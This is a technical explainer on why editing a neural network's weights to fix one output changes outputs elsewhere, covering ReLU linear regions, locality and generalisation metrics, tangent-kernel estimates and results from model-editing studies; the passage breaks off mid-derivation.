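# Why editing a neural network's weights to change behaviour at one input can alter its behaviour globally

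## What a weight edit is and how its side effects are measured

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) altered a single fact in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, so that its output would state that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model could no longer generate coherent text, and it scored close to random guessing on three standard tests.

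A neural network computes its outputs from a large set of numbers, its weights, which are set during training and which it then uses for every input. A *weight edit* is a deliberate change to some of these weights after training, made to alter the output at chosen inputs, the *target inputs*. Any unintended change in output at other inputs is a *side effect*. GPT-J's breakdown is an extreme case, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) has since traced such failures to causes that have a simple fix. Usually the damage is smaller. For example, a language model gives a new and wrong answer to a question about a neighbouring subject, or an image classifier loses a few points of accuracy on pictures unrelated to the correction. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out why side effects are possible. In most networks, the prediction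 for one input depends on all the weights, so an update that corrects one prediction can worsen others.

### Layers, features and linear regions

A feed-forward network is made of *layers* that run in sequence. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by its own weight, adds the products and a constant (the *bias*), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is *ReLU*, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

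Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output:

> inputs x₁, x₂ → weighted sums z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ → ReLU → features h₁, h₂ → output y = h₁ + h₂

The weights are the multipliers: 1, 2, 2 and −1 going into the middle layer, and 1 and 1 coming out of it. The −1 added in z₁ is a bias. A layer between input and output is a *hidden* layer. The numbers it produces for a given input are that input's *features*, and they are all the next layer receives. For the input (0.9, 0.9), the two sums are 1.7 and 0.9. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so y is 2.6. For (0.2, 0.1), the first sum is −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0, so y equals the second sum, 0.3.

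Where both units are active, ReLU changes nothing and the network reduces to y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Where only the second unit is active, it reduces to y = 2x₁ − x₂. A *linear region* is a set of inputs for which the same ReLU units are active, so the network computes a single linear function there. In the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, this network has four linear regions, with both units active, only the first, only the second, or neither. The network's graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

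Practical networks have many more layers. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) tests its repair method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. Layers near the input are called *early* layers, and layers near the output are called *late* layers.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alternates between attention, which carries information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes each feed-forward block as a two-layer network of the kind above, with one weight matrix, a nonlinearity, and a second weight matrix.

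### Why people edit instead of retraining

The thorough way to fix a wrong output is to add the right answer to the training data and retrain the network from scratch. This often takes too long. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training even SqueezeNet, which is tiny by current standards, takes days or weeks. They note that the training data may also be unavailable because it contains private medical records or sensitive intellectual property, has been lost, or had to be deleted under privacy rules. Fu and Li add that the network may come from a third party.

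Some faults must be fixed sooner than retraining allows. A network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions may, in certain situations, advise a turn towards the oncoming aircraft. Sinitsin and colleagues cite a bad machine translation that led to a person's arrest.

*Fine-tuning* takes less computation than retraining from scratch. It continues training on a small set of new examples, adjusting the weights step by step to lower the error on them. This further training can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this loss by fine-tuning SqueezeNet on 100 photographs of a kind that image classifiers commonly get wrong, until it classified all of them correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 8.2 or 10.2 percentage points, depending on the training settings. With 752 photographs, it fell by 13.4 or 15.4 points.

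### What should change and what should stay

Suppose a language model names a former president when asked "Who is the president of Mexico?" An edit should change its answer to "Claudia Sheinbaum", an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026). The edited model should give the same answer to "Who currently leads Mexico?" Its answer to an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for, should stay the same as before the edit. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) pairs the Messi question with a similar edit.

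An editor thus has three aims: success at the target input, *generalisation* to inputs that should share the correction, and *locality*, which is how much the outputs for other inputs stay the same. Papers on language models often call locality *specificity*.

It is not always easy to tell which answers an edit should change. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define the *scope* of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer it affects, which includes much more than paraphrases. For example, an edit that replaces Theresa May with Boris Johnson as British prime minister should also make the model treat the statement that May holds the office as false. Other inputs resemble those in the scope but fall outside it. An edit that corrects the class of one warship, the USS Lawrence, should not change the model's answer to the same question about the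 USS Sumner.

Generalisation and locality conflict because both depend on how much inputs have in common inside the network. A lookup table that stores the new answer for one exact wording is perfectly local, but, as Sinitsin and colleagues note, it fails when the wording changes. To also change the answer to "Who currently leads Mexico?", a weight edit has to act on features that this question shares with the original wording. But "What is the capital of Mexico?" and "Who is the president of Peru?" have some of those features too. An edit that acts on too few shared features misses the paraphrase, and one that acts on too many changes the answer about Peru.

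The edited example does not determine how far the change should extend to other inputs. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that an edit request to a language model specifies the output only for its own text. Many different models, possibly infinitely many, therefore satisfy the request exactly but give different outputs on other prompts. Which of these models the edit produces depends on the network's state before the edit and on the editing method, including choices such as which layer it may change.

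Ye and colleagues use the example of MEMIT, a method that rewrites feed-forward weights in several middle layers. An edit is meant to install the rule "for this subject and this relation, give the new answer", but the cruder rule "for this subject, give the new answer" fits the edited example just as well. In their tests, the edits spread mostly to other relations of the same subject. When they asked three edited models about a different relation of the same subject, the models ranked the new answer above the correct one in 70 to 75 percent of cases, compared with 18 to 21 percent when the question kept the relation and changed the subject.

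An edit's side effects also depend on shared wording, even where meaning differs. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) applied an editor called AlphaEdit and then tested prompts about unrelated facts. The most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) changed for 56.6 percent of the prompts worded like the edited one, and for 49.3 percent of prompts about the same unrelated facts in different words. The gap is consistent across the paper's measures but not large. Most of the disturbance affected both sets of prompts, so shared wording explains only part of it.

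### Measuring success, generalisation and locality

*Success at the target*, also called efficacy or reliability, is the share of target inputs at which the edited model gives the desired output. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) requires the new answer to be the most probable of all possible outputs. Meng and colleagues use a more lenient test on their benchmark, CounterFact, and require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, so scores from the two tests are not comparable.

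For language models, generalisation is usually measured by repeating the same test on paraphrases. For image classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur measure it as the gain in accuracy on similar inputs outside the repair set. For instance, after repairing a network on some fog-covered handwritten digits, they measure the gain in accuracy on other foggy digits.

The survey *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) defines locality as the share of unrelated inputs for which the model's output stays the same after an edit. Results depend heavily on which unrelated inputs the tester picks. CounterFact uses facts about subjects similar to the edited one. For example, one of its edits inserts the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, and the matching locality test uses prompts about other physicists. The model passes if it still assigns physics a higher probability than medicine for them.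 Meng and colleagues found that randomly chosen facts were a poor test because damage is most likely in facts about similar subjects.

CounterFact scores show the conflict between the aims. The results below include both plain fine-tuning and a constrained version, which limits how far the weights can move. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on a model that looks up part of its knowledge in a separate memory.

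| Study | Edit | Success at target (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | none | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| Cai and colleagues | none | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| | fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| | constrained fine-tuning | 15.3 | 12.5 | 83.3 |

After plain fine-tuning, GPT-J gave the new answer for nearly every paraphrase, but also for nearly every neighbour. Adding the constraint protected the neighbours, but the model then failed to give the new answer for half the paraphrases. In the newer comparison, the constrained edit had high locality because it hardly changed the model's answers, even at the edited input. An unedited model has the best locality score, so the score means little without the success rate.

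The conflict varies in severity. ROME, Meng and colleagues' method, scored 99.1 percent on paraphrases and 78.9 percent on neighbours for GPT-J. Yang and colleagues also used ROME for the Twitter edit, and the average score over 2,000 edits can be high even if a few of them are ruinous. The conflict also gets worse as edits accumulate. *KLOD* (2026) reports 99.7 percent success but 44.75 percent locality on CounterFact after 3,000 successive edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, and no other editor in its comparison had better locality.

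### Drawdown and perplexity

*Drawdown* is the accuracy before an edit minus the accuracy after it, in percentage points, on inputs unrelated to the repair. The falls of 8 to 15 points on SqueezeNet are drawdowns. Measuring drawdown requires correct labels, whereas locality compares the edited model with the original and, as *HoReN* (2026) notes, not with the truth. An edit can therefore reduce locality without causing any drawdown. Suppose that, on 100 unrelated images, an edit turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, and leaves the other 90 unchanged. Drawdown is zero and locality is 90 percent, but anyone who relied on the five lost answers now gets wrong ones.

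In these forms, both measures detect only changes in the final answer. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) measured locality more finely with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to all possible outputs. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge, so it can detect a shift that leaves the top answer unchanged.

*Perplexity* tests general ability at language without reference to any particular fact. The tester runs the model over ordinary human text and records the probability p that it gave to each token before seeing it. For a text of N tokens,

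perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ).

A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. GPT-J scored about 50 before editing, and the worst single edit that Yang and colleagues found raised its perplexity to 184,391. They treat a perplexity above 1,000 as *collapse*, the loss of general ability across unrelated tasks.

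The researchers used perplexity because running a full set of tests after every edit takes too long, while measuring perplexity on 50 sentences was enough to identify a broken model. It also detected damage that the locality score did not, including a collapsed model with perfect locality. But perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so one wrong answer about a neighbouring physicist would barely change it.

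## Why changing one weight changes the output at distant inputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the problem with a network that has one input x and one output y, so that its entire behaviour fits on a graph. It has three hidden ReLU units, one of which is active only for negative x. For x between 0 and 2, the other two give

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The second term is zero up to x = 1, and the output falls along the line y = −x. Beyond x = 1, the second term rises as fast as the first falls, so the output stays at −1.

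Now suppose that the output at x = 1 should be 0 instead of −1. In the last unit, x has a weight of 1. Changing that weight to 2, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do, turns the unit into ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 1 the unit now adds 1 to the output, which becomes 0 as desired. Other outputs change too:

| x | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 (target) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
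| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The change at any x is ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 1). Up to x = 0.5 both terms are zero, so the output doesn't change. Between 0.5 and 1 only the first term is positive, and the change is 2x − 1. Above 1 both terms are positive, and the change is (2x − 1) − (x − 1) = x. The side effect therefore grows as x moves further above the target. At x = 2 it is twice as large as the correction, and if the input could reach 100, the output there would change by 100.

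### Slope and boundary move together

The edit gave the line a slope of 1 to the right of x = 1, where it had been flat. It also enlarged the linear region in which the last unit is active, which now begins at 0.5. The same weight sets both the linear function inside a region and the position of the region's boundary, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call *coupling*.

With a positive weight w, the last unit computes ReLU(wx − 1), which switches on at x = 1/w and contributes a slope of w beyond that point. No choice of w makes the unit both switch on at x = 1 and contribute a slope of 2. Getting both requires also changing the bias to −2, which makes the unit ReLU(2x − 2).

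Coupling also makes an edit hard to judge from a small trial. At x = 0.75, the unit contributes ReLU(0.75w − 1). As w increases from 1, this stays at zero until w reaches 4/3, then rises. Someone who tried w = 1.3 would conclude that the edit doesn't affect the output at x = 0.75, yet at w = 2 the output there has risen by 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that the effect of a weight on a fixed input "jumps" whenever the input passes into another linear region. In this network, the output changes continuously with the weight, but its rate of change jumps. They attribute the difficulty of computing exact repairs to coupling, and propose a decoupled network, which uses separate weights for the boundaries and the values.

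### A ReLU unit has no far edge

Most networks have many inputs, and each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of all of them plus a bias. The points in input space where this sum is zero form a *hyperplane*, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how the hyperplane cuts the input space into two half-spaces. The unit's output is positive on one and zero on the other. The hyperplane is the only boundary of each half-space, so the side where the output is positive extends indefinitely.

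If an edit adds δ to a unit's weight on the i-th input number, the unit's sum changes by δ · xᵢ. If the input is on the unit's active side both before and after the edit, the output of a network with a single hidden layer changes by that amount times the unit's outgoing weight. This change depends on the input only through xᵢ, so the input's distance from the target has no other effect.

The two-input network from Fu and Li, y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), shows which inputs a weight edit affects. Raising the first weight from 1 to 2 increases the output at (0.9, 0.9) from 2.6 to 3.5. The output at (0.9, 0.2) also increases by 0.9, because x₁ is the same. At (0, 0.9) the first unit is active, but the output doesn't change because the edited weight multiplies zero. At (0.2, 0.1) the output doesn't change because the unit is inactive before and after the edit. The edit also rotates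 the unit's activation boundary around the point (0, 0.5), from the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 to the line 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. The two lines get further apart with distance from that point, and inputs between them with positive x₁, such as (0.4, 0.2), now activate the unit.

Biases spread differently from weights. In the one-input network, at least three edits would raise the output at x = 1 from −1 to 0. Their effects elsewhere are:

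| Edit | x = −1 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 (target) | x = 1.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last unit's weight, 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Last unit's bias, −1 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bias on the output, 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit's bias is not multiplied by x, so its effect levels off at 1, but it still changes the output at every larger input. An output bias has no ReLU after it, so changing it shifts the output by the same amount at every input.

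Real inputs have limits, such as a pixel's maximum brightness, so the change cannot grow forever. But these limits come from the data, and nothing in the unit stops the change from growing until the input reaches them.

Adjusting many weights at once can keep the change near the target if the network has only one input variable. For example, ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) is a bump that peaks at x = 1 and is zero outside the interval from 0 to 2. With two or more input variables and a single hidden layer, a change in output cannot be confined to a bounded area. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that the slope of such a network changes by the same amount all along a hyperplane, so a crease in the graph is equally sharp everywhere and never ends. Subtracting the original network from the edited one gives another network with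 one hidden layer, so the creases of this difference never end either. If the edit changed outputs only inside a bounded area, the difference would be zero outside it and have no creases there, so it could have no creases at all. It would then be a single linear function that is zero outside the area, and therefore zero inside it too.

A second hidden layer removes this obstacle because its units can be made to respond only where several first-layer conditions hold at once. Patch networks rely on this. The effect of an ordinary edit to existing weights is not automatically confined in this way.

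### Later layers repeat an edit in many places

Depth can also spread an edit's effects beyond a single half-space of inputs. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a layer can map several separate regions of its input to the same features. The next layer therefore performs the same computation on all of these regions.

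Their simplest example is the absolute value, which two ReLU units can produce: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Placing this before the edited unit from the one-input network turns ReLU(x − 1) into ReLU(|x| − 1). Changing the weight from 1 to 2 now changes the unit's output by |x| wherever |x| is at least 1. An edit made for x = 1 therefore has the same effect at x = −1, and only inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 are unaffected.

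Montúfar and colleagues call this *folding*. The absolute value folds the line once, so editing a weight after the fold affects both halves, just as one cut through a folded sheet of paper leaves several holes. Further layers can fold the line again, so the number of copies of the edit can grow exponentially with depth. If each of three layers folded a line into four segments, a later weight would act in the same way on 64 segments.

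Those weights are chosen to show what depth makes possible, and training need not produce such neat folds. Montúfar and colleagues looked for a weaker effect in a trained network by taking two examples that activated a hidden unit to a similar degree and adjusting one until the activations were equal. The other units in the layer could still respond differently to the two examples. But if an edit changes one of the hidden unit's outgoing weights by δ, the next unit's sum changes by δ times the activation, so the first effect is the same for both examples.

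Balestriero and colleagues describe a five-layer image classifier that separates photographs of Egyptian cats from photographs of tabbies. The boundary between the two classes is a single hyperplane of the final layer, which looks heavily folded when traced back through the four earlier layers to the space of images. Moving that hyperplane moves the class boundary along its whole length. Editing an earlier layer instead shifts the folds, because the hyperplanes of later layers bend wherever they cross earlier ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that in deeper networks, changing any weight can change all of the linear pieces.

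Some weight changes don't affect the output at any input, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues list several. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. For instance, ½ReLU(2x − 2) equals ReLU(x − 1). A unit in the second hidden layer whose incoming weights and bias are all negative never becomes active, because the features it receives are never negative. Small edits to its weights therefore don't change the network's output at any input.

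The number of inputs an edit reaches is also a poor guide to how much it changes them. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a single weight to zero in Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. Its perplexity on ordinary text diverged from 8.08 to infinity. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of four-choice science questions, fell from 80.3 to 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give. Earlier research had located this weight by looking for weights that cause unusually large activations. Such weights have this effect whatever the kind of text. In the smaller model OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

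In five other models, they instead zeroed the two largest weights and found no measurable effect. Those weights also take part in the computation for every input, and in one of the models they were larger than the top weights of OLMo-1B. The comparison between the two groups of models is imperfect because they chose the weights differently, and the five may contain critical weights that a search by size misses. But the result does show that a weight's size is not a reliable guide to the damage from zeroing it.

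### Shared weights are also why networks generalise

In a lookup table, changing the entry for x = 1 doesn't affect the entries for 1.5 and 2, but the table has no output for x = 1.2 unless someone has added that entry. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, puts lookup tables and neural networks at opposite ends of a spectrum from stability to sensitivity to new information. Networks generalise because their internal representations of different inputs overlap, and the same overlap makes them lose old information when they learn something new.

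Some methods, such as decision trees, fall in between. A decision tree sorts inputs into regions and stores an answer for each, so editing one answer changes the output only in that region. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes such methods as giving each region its own set of parameters. The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of regions. In a neural network, each parameter affects the output at many inputs that are not close to one another, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

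A count makes the difference concrete. According to a formula that Montúfar and colleagues cite, n hyperplanes divide a space of d dimensions into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n hyperplanes. A network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 241 weights and biases. It can have up to 616,666 linear regions. With so few weights there is no way to give each region one of its own, and a change to any weight that matters must show up in many regions at once.

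This sharing is useful because what a network learns from some inputs carries over to others that it has never seen. In the one-input network, suppose the correct output above x = 0.5 is x − 1. Then the edit made for x = 1 also corrects the outputs at 1.5 and 2, which would count as good generalisation. But if the old output of −1 was correct at those inputs, the same change to the network's arithmetic makes them wrong.

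### Editing fewer weights does not confine the change

Fu and Li argue that restricting an edit to one layer or a handful of weights constrains only the edit's structure, not how the mapping from inputs to outputs changes. Such restrictions are often chosen to make the computation easier. The edit can still make a correct output wrong, however far its input is from the one being repaired. This happened in the one-input network, where the edit changed only one weight.

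A new repair can undo an earlier one. Suppose that, after the edit at x = 1, someone tries to use the same weight to restore the output at x = 2 to −1, where it should have stayed. The output there is −2 + ReLU(2w − 1), which equals −1 only when w = 1. That is the weight's original value, so restoring it also returns the output at x = 1 to −1. Getting both outputs right requires changing something besides w.

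Training a few weights can harm a model's answers to unseen questions more than training many. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions and tested it on others it had not seen, where it scored 60.65 percent before training. When they trained only the 100 highest-ranked of its critical weights, out of 1.28 billion weights in total, accuracy fell to 25.30 percent, although the error on the training questions went down. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64.18 percent, in a single run. LoRA, which adjusts whole weight matrices through a smaller set of trained numbers, raised it to 66.88 percent with 2.1 million of those numbers. The size of the changes also differed, since training the critical weights alone moved them by 8.19 percent on average, compared with 0.15 percent under LoRA.

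## Estimating how far an edit will spread

For a network with one input variable, we can plot the output before and after an edit and compare the two graphs at every point. A network that processes photographs or text has far too many possible inputs to compare them all. But if the edit is small, we can use calculus to estimate how it will change the output at any chosen input before making the edit.

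### The first-order rule

The estimate uses the *gradient* of the output, a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the output for a given input changes as that weight increases. Write f(x) for the output at input x, and ∇f(x) for its gradient. If an edit changes the weights by a small amount Δw, then

> change in f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δw

The dot is an *inner product*: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

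Fine-tuning makes its edits in steps of gradient descent. A loss function L measures the error at the target input x\*, and each step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With a learning rate α, the step is Δw = −α · L′ · ∇f(x\*), where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at the target. Putting this into the formula above gives

> change in f(x) ≈ −α · L′ · K(x, x\*), where K(x, x\*) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x\*)

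K is the *tangent kernel*. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) uses this rule to study why networks forget. α and L′ are the same for every x, so only K makes the change differ between inputs. The output at x moves in the same direction as at the target if K is positive and in the opposite direction if K is negative. Dividing K(x, x\*) by K(x\*, x\*) gives the *relative change*, the change at x as a multiple of the change at the target.

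*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses in its definition that the kernel depends on the network's current weights. Much of the theory concerns a simpler, fixed kernel. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) explains that in regression problems, as a network gets wider, its kernel approaches a limit that stays constant during training. Real networks have finite width, so an editor has to compute K from the current weights and recompute it once they have changed a lot.

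### Splitting the kernel by layer

For a network with one hidden layer, the kernel is short enough to write out. Let hidden unit j have incoming weights vⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weight uⱼ, and let σ be the activation function:

> f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ · hⱼ(x), where hⱼ(x) = σ(vⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The output changes with uⱼ at the rate hⱼ(x), which is simply the unit's feature. It changes with the bias bⱼ at the rate uⱼσ′ⱼ(x), where σ′ⱼ(x) is the slope of the activation function at that unit. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The rates for the incoming weights are the same number multiplied by the inputs. Multiplying the rates at x by those at x\* and adding them up gives

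> K(x, x\*) = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x\*) + (x · x\* + 1) · Σⱼ uⱼ² σ′ⱼ(x) σ′ⱼ(x\*)

The first sum comes from the output layer and is the inner product of the two inputs' features. The rest comes from the first layer, and for ReLU it includes only units that are active at both inputs. Lan and colleagues print this formula with the sum of all the uⱼ² as a separate factor in front of the last sum. This is a mistake, because each unit's slope should be multiplied by its own outgoing weight. The preceding line of their proof is correct.

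Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2), with both outgoing weights equal to 1, and the target x\* = 1. Only the first unit is active there. If the weights are listed in the order u₁, u₂, v₁, v₂, b₁, b₂, the gradient at the target is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), and at x = 5 it is (5, 3, 5, 5, 1, 1). Their inner product is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. The split formula gives the same result:

| x | Output-layer term | First-layer term | K(x, 1) | Relative change |
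|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (target) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 3.67 |

A small step that corrects the output at input 1 therefore moves the output at input 5 almost four times as far and leaves the output at −1 unchanged. The misprinted formula would give 5 at the target, but the correct value is the gradient's squared length, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

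If an edit changes only some of the weights, only the terms for those weights count. In this example, a step in the output layer alone would move the output five times as much at 5 as at the target, and a step in the first layer alone would move it three times as much. The example has only two hidden units, so it doesn't show which layer is better to edit in general.

The split also explains why an edit can spread between inputs even when they have different features. Lan and colleagues consider *sparse* features, where most of the numbers are zero for any given input. Two unrelated inputs then rarely have a nonzero feature in common, so the output-layer term is close to zero. But the first-layer term depends on slopes, and a unit whose feature is zero can still have a steep slope. The activation function tanh, for instance, equals 0 at 0 but has a slope of 1 there.

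### Trained networks spread edits less, but still widely

In the two-unit example, the only unit active at the target is also active at every larger x, so the relative change can keep growing as x increases. A wide network has thousands of units that switch on and off at different inputs. As the input moves farther from the target, more of these units switch, and fewer of those active at the target remain active.

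He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, tested whether this keeps changes local. They trained two networks to separate two classes of points lying on interleaved curves that wind around a torus. During training, they took one gradient step on a point and measured how much the network's output changed at another point of the same class, divided by how much it changed at the first. They compared this ratio with the distance between the two points along the curve. One network had a single hidden layer of 40,960 ReLU units. The other was the same size but had no nonlinearity, so it could compute only a linear function of its input.

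In the ReLU network, the relative change fell steadily with distance (correlation −0.97) and averaged 0.44. In the linear network, the correlation was only −0.48 and the average relative change was 0.68. He and Su call a network *locally elastic* if a step on one input changes its outputs a lot for similar inputs and only a little for dissimilar ones.

Their formula for the linear network explains its figures. The relative change is |x · x′ + 1| / (|x|² + 1). The points of each class lie close to a circle of radius 8 around the origin, so this is nearly |cos θ| for two points separated by an angle θ. The change falls to zero about a quarter of the way round the circle and rises to almost 1 on the far side, where the output moves almost as far as at the target but in the opposite direction. The average of |cos θ| around a circle is 0.64, close to the measured 0.68.

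For the ReLU network, He and Su multiply the same expression by the share of the target's active units that are also active at the other point. Points on opposite sides share few active units, so this factor removes most of the effect on the far side. The formula assumes a very wide network with random weights and leaves out changes to the output layer, so it explains the pattern better than the exact values.

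They also tested a large image classifier, ResNet-152, with gradient steps on 50 photographs of tabby cats. They report that the predictions for tiger cats changed significantly more than those for warplanes. In one example, the warplane was closer to the tabby, pixel by pixel, than the tiger cat was, yet its prediction changed far less, so similarity inside the network seems to matter more than similarity of the raw images. However, the torus experiment is stronger evidence, because the average relative changes printed in the paper for ResNet-152 are 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes, which suggests the opposite.

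Networks are usually edited after training, so it matters how locality changes during training. Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, trained a five-layer network to compute the sum of the absolute values of 50 random numbers. The relative change rose quickly early in training, while the error was falling fast, and then stayed large. In this task, a correction made after training would spread further than one made near the start.

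Image classifiers behaved differently. Dan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, on house numbers and on photographs of planes, cars and ships, and measured relative change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A training step on one image affected other images of its class about equally strongly throughout training, while its effect on other classes declined. The original measure, by He and Su, did not separate the classes in this way, so the finding depends on the measure used. The finding would also be little help to someone correcting the label of one ship, because the edit would affect images of other ships most.

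Even in the ReLU network on the torus, correcting one point moved the other points by nearly half as much on average. Lan and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are not local enough to prevent forgetting. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to reproduce the curve sin(πx) between 0 and 2, then edited its output at x = 1.5 from −1 to −1.5. The edit succeeded, but with ReLU units it changed the whole curve. In another test, they trained the network on 200 points of the curve, once each, from left to right. Its final mean squared error was 0.47, barely below the 0.5 it would get by outputting zero everywhere. They also propose a bell-shaped activation function that keeps both kinds of change much more local.

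### What the kernel predicts in language models

The kernel of a language model can be split in a similar way. The model's last step multiplies the features of the text so far by a matrix to score every possible next token. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) divides the kernel into a term from this matrix, which depends only on how similar the features of two texts are, and a term from all the earlier layers.

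Even unrelated texts have similar features. Tomihari measured their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average between distinct samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. A step in the output matrix that makes a token more probable after one text therefore tends to make it more probable after most others. Tomihari proves that if the features of two texts have a positive inner product, the token that gains most from the step is always the one it reinforced. Any finer distinction between texts must come from the earlier layers.

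Gradients can also help predict which related facts will change with an edit. For example, a model edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria should also name Arabic as his language. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of an original fact and a related one, then edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. The more similar the gradients, the better the edited models answered questions about the related facts, with correlations of up to 0.85.

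Similar gradients also accompanied some of the errors. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar. When asked about his language, a model might also answer "Syria", and the gradient for that wrong answer was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the one for "Arabic". The similarity between gradients for Chinese and English versions of a fact was close to zero, and edits made in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

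Gradient similarity looks less useful for predicting side effects. When Qin and colleagues tested facts that the edit should have left alone, they found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability. Part of the strong correlation for related facts may also come from a difference between successful and failed edits, since the data form two separate clusters.

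Cosine similarity also leaves out the lengths of the gradients, so finding the size of a side effect requires K itself. In the two-unit example, the cosine between the gradients at 1 and 5 is only 0.68, but the output at 5 moves 3.67 times as far as the output at the target, 1, because the gradient at 5 is more than five times as long. A cosine can never exceed 1, so it can't reflect a movement larger than the target's.

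Another approach is to learn from past corrections which examples a model tends to forget. Jin and Ren (2024) trained two kinds of forecaster in *What Will My Model Forget?* One was based on the assumption that a correction changes the output scores of a forgotten example in much the same way as those of the corrected one. It worked reasonably well on the language model BART but failed on T5. The other, a less interpretable classifier based on inner products between learned representations of the examples, forecast better across several set-ups. Retraining the model on the examples it was likely to forget reduced the forgetting.

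### Where the estimate fails

The first-order rule treats each gradient as fixed, but the edit itself changes the gradients. In the two-unit example, write s for −α · L′, the factor that sets the size of the step. One step changes u₁ and v₁ from 1 to 1 + s and b₁ from 0 to s. For positive x, the exact change in the output is

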